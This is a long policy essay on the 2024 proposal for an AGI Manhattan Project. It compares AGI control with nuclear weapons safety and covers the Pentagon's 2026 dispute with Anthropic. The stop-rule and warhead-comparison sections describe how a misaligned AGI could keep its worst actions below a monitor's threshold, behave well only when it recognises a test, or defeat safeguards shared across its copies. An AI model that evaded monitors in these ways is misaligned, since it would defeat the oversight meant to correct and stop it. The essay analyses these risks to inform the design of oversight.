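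The commission probably wasn't relying on secret evidence, although its members received classified briefings and can put material in a classified annex. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, had argued for acting without evidence. He told Axios in February 2025 that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. Axios asked whether the matter had become more urgent because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that impressed American engineers. DeepSeek's success showed that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans had thought, but not that their government was racing for AGI.

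Kuiken's rule is defensible as a precaution. If being second would be a disaster, it's sensible to prepare for a Chinese effort that nobody has detected. But he didn't apply the rule to AGI itself. In 2024 nobody had evidence either way about whether an AGI would escape control. Someone who assumes the worst about Beijing because the stakes are high and the information is poor has the same reasons to assume the worst about an untested AGI, or at least to pay someone to investigate it.

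### Kuiken's answer about loss of control

In the same interview, Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, how the commissioners had factored in some people's concerns that humans could lose control of AGI, and whether they thought those concerns were real.

Kuiken answered that he would rather the United States government had "this capability" and would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which people would have to confront and discuss.

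He didn't say how the commissioners had factored in the concern. They probably hadn't, since a commissioner who remembered debating it would have had good reason to mention it. His phrase "definitely risks" suggests that he thought the danger was real, but he didn't say which risks he meant. Although Axios had asked what would happen if no government could use AGI, most of his answer was about which government should have it, which assumes that one could use it.

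A race to AGI could end in at least three ways. The United States could build it first and control it, China could do the same, or whoever builds it first could lose control of it. Kuiken ranked an American AGI above a Chinese one, as nearly every American official would. He didn't say where an uncontrolled AGI ranked, and no one can judge a crash program without knowing that.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a crash program would raise America's chance of building AGI first from 60 to 80 percent, but the extra haste would also raise the chance of losing control of the first AGI, whoever builds it, from 10 to 30 percent.

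| How the race ends | Without a crash program | With a crash program |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is first and keeps control | 54% | 56% |
| China is first and keeps control | 36% | 14% |
| Whoever is first loses control | 10% | 30% |

The program hardly raises the chance of the result Kuiken wants, even though it makes the United States much more likely to get there first. It mostly replaces an AGI that Beijing controls with one that nobody controls, and whether that's an improvement depends on which is worse. If haste raised the chance of losing control only from 10 to 12 percent, the chance of an American AGI under control would rise to about 70 percent, and the program would look much better. So a hawk could accept everything alignment researchers say about the danger and still favor a race, if he thought racing would add little to it. The commissioners never estimated how much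 racing would add, or acknowledged that they needed to.

Axios condensed its interview with Kuiken, and he may have meant that a government would handle a dangerous machine more carefully than a company would. A government project could work in guarded facilities, keep the system off the internet, and stop when its director ordered it to. This is a serious argument, and some people who worry about alignment have made it. But the commissioners proposed contracts with private companies and didn't give the government any of these powers. When Axios asked what the program would involve, Kuiken said they had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

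On regulation, Schriver said he didn't think the Trump administration was "completely allergic" to rules in this field, so the lack of them didn't concern him yet. He would be more concerned if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead. Both men acknowledged a problem, but neither suggested that anyone start working on it. Their acknowledgement puts the interview at "mention", one step above the written recommendation.

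### Supporters and critics

Kuiken made the case for the program most forcefully at a hearing when the report came out. If China reached AGI first, he said, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". Kuiken had been a national security aide to Senate Democrats, while Schriver had run Asia policy at the Pentagon in the first Trump administration. Outside the commission, Chris Wright, who became energy secretary in 2025, also repeatedly called AI the country's second Manhattan Project.

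Safety advocates, including Max Tegmark, objected that a race was likely to produce something nobody could control. Lovely added that the United States was now the only superpower with a government commission publicly calling for a militarized race, and that the commissioners had no plan for controlling what they wanted to build. Some also worried that the call would bring about the race it assumed. If Chinese leaders had not yet decided to pursue AGI as a weapon, they would have a reason to once Congress's advisers demanded that America do so.

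Some critics of the proposal were hawkish. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, weeks after Wang ran a newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War".

Other people objected more to the choice of model than to the idea of a large public program. Lovely repeated a remark that it was telling that the commissioners hadn't called for an Apollo Project, after the program that put Americans on the moon. Kuiken seems to have seen little difference. He told Axios that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were both "contracts with industry to accomplish the objective", which suggests that he liked the Manhattan Project for its approach to procurement.

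### What became of the proposal

Congress does not appear to have established or funded the program. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, but Axios noted that Congress was mostly busy with the budget.

In November 2025 the commissioners put a different proposal first. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, described it as a new federal powerhouse that would combine export controls, sanctions enforcement and technology monitoring. AGI and loss of control don't appear in any of that year's unclassified recommendations. The eighth of the 28 recommendations, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is classified, so it may still include the AGI program.

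The commissioners later applied the reasoning behind the AGI program to quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. They asked for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and warned that being first could have irreversible consequences. This time they said openly that they were presuming China was racing and probably hiding its best work. That's an improvement on 2024, because readers can see which part of the argument is an assumption.

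In 2025 the commissioners came closest to the subject of control in a recommendation on autonomous systems such as robots and drones. They wanted the Pentagon to deploy these quickly, including in combat, and the State Department to work with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons. A White House task force would report within 180 days. The recommendation addressed what countries might do with such weapons but didn't cover weapons that stop following orders.

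By the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, 2026, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. Both had defended the AGI program to Axios, but none of the report's ten chapter titles mentions AGI. One chapter is about Chinese data and another is about China's bid to control the "AI stack", meaning everything from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations, doesn't mention AGI or loss of control either. The summary may leave things out, but it would probably have included a second call for a Manhattan Project.

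Kuiken's priorities had changed too. In August 2026 he told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He was promoting a new study of how China collects factory and business data that American companies can't get from the internet. The article also quotes Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology, who says that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. If he's right, Chinese officials probably read the 2024 recommendation as a sign of what Washington intended, whether or not Congress acted on it.

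One of the 2026 recommendations is relevant to loss of control. The commissioners want independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure, national security work or other sensitive areas, and the permission would expire after a set time. On the scale used here, that is a binding limit on AI. It is also close to what many safety researchers want for every powerful model. But the commissioners worry about stolen data and hacking, and they apply the rule only to models from China, so an American model that ignored its operators would not need an assessment.

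The commission's vocabulary shows the same priorities. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which its staff published in June 2026 to help Congress with technical terms, has entries for "AI slop" and "data poisoning" but none for AGI, alignment or loss of control. It mentions AGI once, under "embodied AI", as something Chinese scientists hope to reach through robots. The entry on agentic AI describes systems that plan and act with little human involvement, but doesn't consider that they might act against instructions. In a press release about the glossary, USCC wrote that the United States and China are pursuing "fundamentally different theories" of how to win at AI, which is hard to reconcile with what Helberg told Reuters in 2024.

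None of this is a retraction, since the commissioners choose new subjects every year and have never said that the AGI program was a mistake. But they haven't treated the program as urgent either, which is odd if they still believe that coming second would mean permanent disadvantage.

### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's aims differ from those of the commission's proposal.

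The commissioners wanted the government to acquire AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science with AI. The order tells the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform where researchers can train specialized models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. The department could succeed by producing a better battery or a cheaper reactor, neither of which requires a system that matches people at everything.

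The funding is also different, because a president can't appropriate money and the order relies on what Congress gives the department. The order doesn't grant the multiyear contracting authority or the DX rating that the commissioners wanted. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of the companies that would have built the commission's AGI are therefore taking part, though they were pursuing AGI anyway with their own money.

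The order's security provisions require the department to protect the platform's data and models and to vet the people who use them. These provisions guard against theft, not misalignment, although the order's less ambitious goal makes misalignment less dangerous than it would be in a race to AGI.

### How well does the comparison with the bomb hold up?

In 1942 the government had to pay for an atomic bomb because no company would have built one. It spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Companies are already trying to build AGI. In 2024 alone, the largest American technology companies put more than $200 billion into data centers and other equipment, much of it for AI. A government program might still offer benefits such as priority for electricity and chips or better protection against spies, but the commissioners didn't explain what the companies were failing to do.

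Kuiken was right that the Manhattan Project relied on contractors. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. But the government owned the plants and everything they produced, and an Army general was in charge. The commissioners didn't say who would own the AGI or who could order it switched off.

The history counts most against the claim about the rival. American scientists pressed for the bomb because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would get one first. But German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. The Americans didn't learn this until late 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon. The project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph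 Rotblat left Los Alamos because the reason for the work was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

Hawks can fairly reply that the mistake was reasonable, because nobody in 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and wrongly dismissing the threat could have left Hitler with a nuclear monopoly. Kuiken's advice to assume that China will surprise us follows the same reasoning. But the Manhattan Project's leaders sent people to find out what the Germans had, and the commissioners' ten main recommendations include nothing comparable for Chinese AGI. Lovely prefers a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four and the United States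 had dozens.

The bomb's history doesn't support the claim of "perpetual strategic disadvantage" either. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets took four, partly because spies at Los Alamos had passed on the design. They came second and were a nuclear superpower for the next four decades. AGI could turn out differently if it improved itself fast enough, but then the case for a race depends on that prediction rather than on the bomb's history.

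Apollo is a better comparison in some ways. It was a civilian program that the government ran largely in public, and losing the race would have hurt the prestige of the Soviet Union or the United States but not its safety. In 1963 President Kennedy even proposed going to the moon together with the Soviets. Apollo's managers were also able to stop. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and the United States still got to the moon first. But a country couldn't use a moon landing to conquer another, so hawks who think AGI would be a decisive weapon will consider Apollo irrelevant, and they are right if one accepts their assumptions.

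The Manhattan Project does offer one precedent that the commissioners could have used. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe calculated that this almost certainly couldn't happen, and other scientists at Los Alamos later did the calculation in more detail. They took the time to check even though they believed they were racing Hitler. Anyone who ran a Manhattan Project for AGI would face a harder version of Teller's question, because there is no theory of AGI behavior from which to calculate the answer.

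## The nuclear always/never dilemma applied to AGI

The physicists at Los Alamos had to answer Teller's question only once, but the people who looked after the finished bombs continually had to keep thousands of weapons ready to explode on the president's order while making sure that none exploded at any other time. The American military has never dealt so thoroughly with any other weapon that might not work as ordered, so its nuclear experience is an obvious place to look for help with an AGI that might not obey.

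The political scientist Peter Feaver used the term "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book about civilian control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a longer version, written in 1993 by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Sagan wrote that civilian leaders expected commanders to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year, even after a nuclear attack on the United States. The leaders also expected commanders never to have a serious accident or permit an unauthorized use. Sagan thought these demands were impossible to meet.

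The journalist Eric Schlosser brought the dilemma to a wide audience in *Command and Control* (2013), which centers on the 1980 explosion of a Titan II missile in its Arkansas silo. According to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, part of a technician's wrench came loose during routine work, bounced off the silo wall and knocked a hole in the fuel tank, an accident nobody had planned for.

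### Why safety costs readiness

Crews handling early American nuclear weapons kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser says that only weapons kept this way are entirely safe. But assembling a bomb takes time. In the late 1950s the military introduced sealed weapons with everything already inside, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted some bombers "fully armed and ready" at all times.

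The records in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show how differently people judged the risk of a nuclear weapons accident. In 1958 a briefer told President Eisenhower that the chance of a sealed weapon exploding by accident "approaches zero". A year later a study at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the weapons' non-nuclear parts, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Its author thought designers had to give up some safety to have useful weapons at all.

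War plans left little time for safeguards to work. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces near the end of the Cold War. Butler said planners had built a system that pushed the president to launch before the first enemy warhead arrived. In such a system, the country could lose its missiles if a safeguard delayed their launch by ten minutes.

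### Coded locks and second officers

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. National Security Archive (2022) describes a Sandia report of October 1961 that recommended coded controls, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. The military resisted them for years because officers feared losing their independence and being left with a useless warhead if a lock jammed in a crisis. In 1981 just over half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. One military advantage of the locks was that the United States could safely spread locked weapons across more of Europe, making them harder for the Soviets to destroy in one attack.

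A lock can also fail because its users don't want it. According to Blair (2015), until 1977 Minuteman nuclear missile crews had to set an unlocking panel to 00000000 before turning the launch keys, and they all knew the code. Blair said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had worried that a secret code wouldn't be available when crews needed it. The Air Force denied to Congress that the code had been 00000000, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). But *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014) quotes Schlosser as writing that more than one source had told him the code was the same throughout the Minuteman force.

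The Air Force probably left the locks open after installing them. Blair and Schlosser's account of this has been flatly denied, but Blair had been a launch officer and Schlosser found other people who agreed.

The crews still had to follow the two-person rule. Two officers compared a launch order with a code from a safe that neither could open alone, and then turned keys too far apart for one person to reach. The rule prevents a single rogue officer from launching, but it also lets either officer block a valid order. Suppose, with invented figures, that each officer independently has a 95 percent chance of carrying out a valid order and a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without one. Requiring both officers cuts the chance of a rogue launch to one in a million, but it also cuts the chance that they carry out a valid order to about 90 percent.

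Some safeguards reduce readiness too much for anyone to accept. The Navy long kept a removable part out of its shipboard nuclear weapons, and a local commander held that part until someone decided to fire. The same arrangement was "intolerable" for missiles on submarines, according to William Stevens, a retired Sandia engineer whose history of weapons safety the National Security Archive obtained.

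### One-point safety and the Goldsboro accident

An implosion bomb works only if the ordinary explosives around its core go off in a nearly perfect pattern. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off its explosives at a single point, as a bullet or a crash might, won't cause a nuclear explosion. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Even without a nuclear explosion, the explosives would scatter plutonium or uranium over the area.

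One-point safety usually interferes little with authorized use, since a working firing system sets off the explosives in the right pattern. An early warhead for Polaris submarine missiles was an exception. Its designers made it one-point safe by putting a wire inside the core, and a motor was supposed to pull the wire out before use. But the wire turned brittle with age and could break or stick, and the Navy discovered in the 1960s that many of these warheads would not have exploded.

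One-point safety also doesn't help if the bomb's own firing system is activated. *Accidents and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives the example of a fire that melts solder and connects the battery to the firing circuit. The firing system then goes through the same steps to detonate the bomb as it would over a target.

Something close to this happened on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Each bomb had a yield of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

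As the plane broke apart, the first bomb twisted out of its rack and its safety pins came out. A generator started, and its pulse switched on a battery and a timer. The parachute opened. The timer ran its full 42 seconds and activated a second, high-voltage battery. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch in its nose closed, which in normal use would have fired it. But the crew had left another switch on "safe", which kept the bomb from charging the device that sets off the detonators.

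The second bomb's parachute didn't open, and the bomb hit a muddy field after its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside the switch. A 1987 Sandia review, quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), says that this bomb's conventional explosives went off, but investigators at the scene in 1961 had found that they didn't.

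*U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (The Commercial Dispatch, 2013) reports that the first bomb had four safety mechanisms. One didn't work in the air, the plane's breakup disabled two more, and the last held. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later described the last as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". A 28-volt current could flip it, and Sandia engineers knew of about thirty cases of such switches accidentally moving to "armed".

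The pins failed partly because they were on cords that let the crew pull them out from the cockpit, and the cords were pulled when the plane broke up. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had wanted to get rid of the cords in 1959 for operational reasons, so safety and readiness sometimes favor the same change. A year before the crash, the Air Force had approved a modification that would have removed the need for the pins, but these two bombs had not yet been modified.

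### Putting a number on "never"

After two more bomber crashes scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, officials capped the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear detonation at one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Spread evenly over ten thousand weapons, that's one in ten billion per weapon per year.

Engineers had to calculate such a number from how each part fails and how the parts affect one another, because no one could check it by waiting for accidents. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't do this calculation for some kinds of accident, or even say how unsafe a given weapon was. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven air-delivered weapons needed repair or retirement. Fowler's colleagues showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, and some of the officials were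 furious. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly stalled.

Keeping to a limit can also mean giving up weapons that commanders want ready. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned bombers on alert from carrying a type of short-range missile in peacetime because of doubts about the safety of its warhead. Designers accept the same trade in newer warheads, which include parts that fail early in a fire so that a burning warhead becomes a dud before its safety switches fail.

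There has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, as the London Review of Books points out. Sagan concluded that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. Schlosser credits partly good engineering and partly luck. One document he obtained lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967, many of them trivial, while the Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents for 1950 to 1980.

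### What "always" and "never" mean for an AGI

For an AGI, "always" means serving the authorized commander even when an enemy tries to prevent it, and "never" means not acting without orders. Both are harder to define for an AGI than for a bomb.

A bomb does nothing until someone orders it to explode, but an AGI defending a military network would act all day under an order as vague as "keep intruders out". If it broke into a foreign hospital's computers to trace an attacker, its operators might disagree about whether the order covered that. Someone would therefore have to decide beforehand what each order allows in situations nobody has seen yet.

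"Always" is difficult because an enemy can cut communications. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which a commander approves beforehand for autonomous weapons that will be out of contact. The weapon can then keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio, but nobody can call it back during that time. The Soviet Union accepted a similar tradeoff with its Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, which can send a prepared launch order if its sensors detect a nuclear strike and the leadership is dead.

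An off switch raises the same problem. If operators can stop an AGI with a code, so can an enemy who steals the code or a vendor that kept a copy. The 2026 rule against vendors disabling military AI favors the "always" side of the dilemma.

Sandia's 1961 report listed the ways a nuclear weapon might go off when it shouldn't. Equipment could malfunction, a fire or crash could damage it, a person could make a mistake, or a person could deliberately set it off without authority. The equivalents for an AGI include software bugs, a damaged network, a badly worded instruction and a rogue officer. Misalignment, which Sandia's engineers had no reason to list, would have to be a fifth item, because it can occur when nothing is broken and nobody is misusing the system.

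### An illustrative stop rule

To illustrate the dilemma, suppose an AGI defending a military network proposes 1,000 actions in an hour. A commander with time to study them all would approve 950 and reject 50. Nobody has that much time, so a monitoring program scores how suspicious each action looks and stops those that score too high.

| Stop rule | Wrong actions stopped, out of 50 | Right actions blocked, out of 950 |
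|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 19 |
| Strict | 45 | 190 |

The strict rule stops 15 more wrong actions and blocks 171 more right ones. It is worth having if a wrong action does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That is probably true in peacetime, when blocking a right action means a delay and a wrong action might shut down a power station. During an attack, blocking 171 right actions might mean losing the network. The commander would therefore be tempted to loosen the rule just when the AGI's mistakes were most dangerous, much as Strategic Air Command allegedly did with its codes.

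A better monitor would ease the conflict. If it could stop 45 wrong actions while blocking only 19 right ones, nobody would want the old loose rule. Engineers have improved nuclear safety devices in this way, so the severity of the dilemma depends on the design.

The table's figures depend, though, on wrong actions looking suspicious. A misaligned AGI that could predict its scores might keep those of its worst actions below the threshold. The strict rule would still block 190 right actions but might let the worst wrong ones through.

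### Who has made the comparison?

Few writers seem to have applied Feaver's dilemma to AGI. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons addresses other questions. For example, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether AGI will break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers from total war.

Others focus on AI inside nuclear command. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its sensors and commanders lists nuclear command and control as one of five priorities, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for banning AI from launch decisions even when people supervise it. Governments have taken more limited steps. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites the US defense law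 for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

Such rules protect warheads from AI but don't cover an AGI that is itself the weapon and could disable a country's networks without involving a warhead.

### Where a warhead is a poor model

Unlike a warhead, an AGI might try to get around its safeguards. At Goldsboro, twisting metal pulled out the pins, but nothing in the bomb was trying to get around the last switch. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, devotes a chapter to strong AI as "an agent in its own right", and the model that attacked the AI Security Institute's own testing systems was already looking for a way around an obstacle. A safeguard that stops accidents may not stop a system that searches for weaknesses in it.

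A warhead is also harder to duplicate than an AGI. The military can count and guard its warheads, and making another takes nuclear material and a factory, whereas copying an AGI means copying files. If the lock is part of the computer that runs the AGI, a copy on another computer may have no lock. Some warheads disable themselves after too many wrong codes, but disabling one copy of an AGI does little if others are running.

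Testing may also be less reliable for AGI. Sandia's engineers could burn a circuit board in a test and expect it to fail the same way in a real crash. An AGI that recognized a test, as current models increasingly do, might behave well during the test but differently in a war.

Finally, warhead designers understand the physics of their weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes a similar distinction within AI. Older automated systems follow if-then rules that people wrote, and they have worked in nuclear operations for decades. The article judged newer AI too immature to run such high-risk tasks without human control. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but developers still can't predict what a model will do by reading its weights. Warheads weren't fully predictable either, since Sandia couldn't say how some of its weapons would behave in a fire, but its engineers knew which parts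 to burn to find out.

An AGI may resemble the officer who holds the launch key more than the weapon. Officers have aims and can hide them, so the Pentagon runs medical and psychological checks on the people who handle nuclear weapons. Stevens worried that the training manuals explained the weapons in enough detail that they could help someone with bad intentions, and he wanted fewer copies around. AI developers have a similar problem when a model's training data describes the safeguards meant to contain it.

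But the two-person rule works because the two officers are different people. Two copies of one AGI would share whatever aims their training had produced, so in the earlier example, the chance of both going rogue would rise from one in a million back to about one in a thousand.

### Does the nuclear model make misalignment look like a reliability fault?

The nuclear comparison might reassure officials about misaligned AGI, though there is little direct evidence because few people have drawn it in public. The nuclear history follows a reassuring pattern in which a bomb nearly explodes, investigators find the weak part, and engineers design a better one while the rest of the arsenal stays on alert. An official who thinks of misalignment this way will expect a fix and see no reason to slow the program.

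Adding redundant safeguards is the usual way to compensate for unreliable ones, but it depends on their failing independently. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all three fail together once in a million. But a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, as the breakup of the plane did at Goldsboro. A misaligned AGI could defeat every safeguard it understood, and it could wait to do so until a moment when failure mattered.

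A hawk could fairly answer that the military cared enough about stray voltage to work on it for decades. An official who treats misalignment as a reliability fault will at least fund work on it, which is more than the 2024 commission proposed. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a run of successful tests that the work was finished.

The nuclear record also suggests that commanders might decide this too early. Wellerstein describes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough". The people who build a technology know how it can fail. The people who rely on it see only the finished data and trust the technology most, while outsiders trust it least. Air Force leaders thought their weapons were safe, and eventually they no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident. When Sandia called its new safety devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers answered that they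 had no "goof off" personnel.

If the pattern holds, generals will trust an AGI more than the engineers who trained it do. Those engineers would also work for companies that want to sell it, a pressure Sandia's engineers didn't face. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* credits Sandia's engineers with gradually persuading the Pentagon to adopt their safety systems, often over the objections of Air Force leaders who feared losing readiness. It helped that they could show burned weapon parts to the people they had to convince. An engineer who distrusted an AGI that had passed all its tests would have no comparable evidence to show.

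## What "control" and "security" mean to hawks and to alignment researchers

Hawks and alignment researchers all want powerful AI to be secure and under control, but they can mean quite different things by those words. By contrast, Sandia's engineers and Air Force generals argued for decades about how safe a hydrogen bomb had to be, but they agreed on what an accidental explosion was.

### Four kinds of control

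Alignment researchers usually use "control" to mean operator control, which is people's ability to direct a system and stop it. Max Tegmark meant this when he warned that a race would produce something "inherently uncontrollable". Some security officials use the word the same way. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, comments on NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum whose drafters wanted military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable". Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes this to mean a system "monitored while it runs, and severable the moment it goes wrong".

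Command authority means that the right person in the chain of command gives the orders. President Trump appealed to it in a February 2026 post about who decides how the military fights: "That decision belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced the post in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But even a president's undisputed right to command a system would not guarantee that it followed his orders.

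The "control" in "export controls" means denial, or keeping chips and models away from China. The Cairo Review traces this approach to the idea that hardware should be "restricted as a way to control AI development". That idea first became popular among people working on alignment, so hawks and researchers sometimes support the same chip rules for different reasons.

Vendor control is the power a company keeps over a system after selling it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in March 2026 that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", referring to Anthropic, an American company.

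### Three kinds of security

"Security" is just as ambiguous. In "national security" it usually means national power, the ability to deter enemies and win wars. Engineers at AI companies more often use it to mean protecting the model from theft, with encrypted storage, guarded buildings and vetted staff. It can also mean what researchers have traditionally called "safety", which is protecting people from harm caused by a model, whether a user ordered the harm or the model acted against its user's wishes.

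The government can consider a company secure in one sense and a security risk in another. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 the government approved Anthropic's model Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. Those reviews assessed whether the company could protect secrets. Within a year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to national security because its contract restricted what the military could do.

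### "America must control AGI"

Suppose a senator tells a hearing that "America must control AGI", and all four witnesses agree. The senator then asks each how to spend a billion dollars on it. An export official wants inspectors to catch smuggled chips. A general wants better training for commanders and clear rules about who may authorize an attack. A Pentagon buyer wants to run the AGI on government computers that its developer can't reach. An alignment researcher wants to find out whether the AGI will stop when told to. Congress could fund the first three requests in full and still not know whether the AGI would stop.

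The cases in this table are invented, and each involves an American AGI.

| What happens | Can its operators direct and stop it? | Do lawful commanders decide how it is used? | Is it out of China's hands? | Is it free of the vendor's hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-guarded AGI ignores its operators | No | Only on paper | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese spies copy an obedient AGI | Yes, and the spies can direct their copy too | Yes, except for the stolen copy | No | Yes |
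| A colonel runs an obedient AGI without permission | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer can switch off an obedient AGI | Yes, until the developer steps in | Only while the developer agrees | Yes | No |

An official who worries mainly about China would see nothing wrong in the first row, and a researcher who asks only whether the system obeys would be satisfied with the second.

Some measures improve one kind of control by weakening another. A developer's remote off switch could stop an AGI that no longer obeys its operators, but it also gives the developer more power over its customers. Locking an AGI away from Chinese spies may also keep out independent researchers who might notice strange behavior. People can therefore easily agree that America must control AGI if they don't have to say which kind of control matters most.

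### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over several of these kinds of control. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

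In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Michael, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

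A system that collects more than its user intended is a small example of what alignment researchers worry about. But engineering wasn't the only reason for the limits. In an essay that January, Amodei argued for "bright red lines" to stop democracies themselves from abusing AI, and a perfectly obedient model would not prevent that abuse.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute. In that account, Hegseth doesn't argue that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He objected that a supplier wanted to decide, and said the department's other vendors would never have a veto over it.

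He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

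Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and condemned "some out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" in a post, using "out-of-control" to describe the company rather than its AI. Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received one before.

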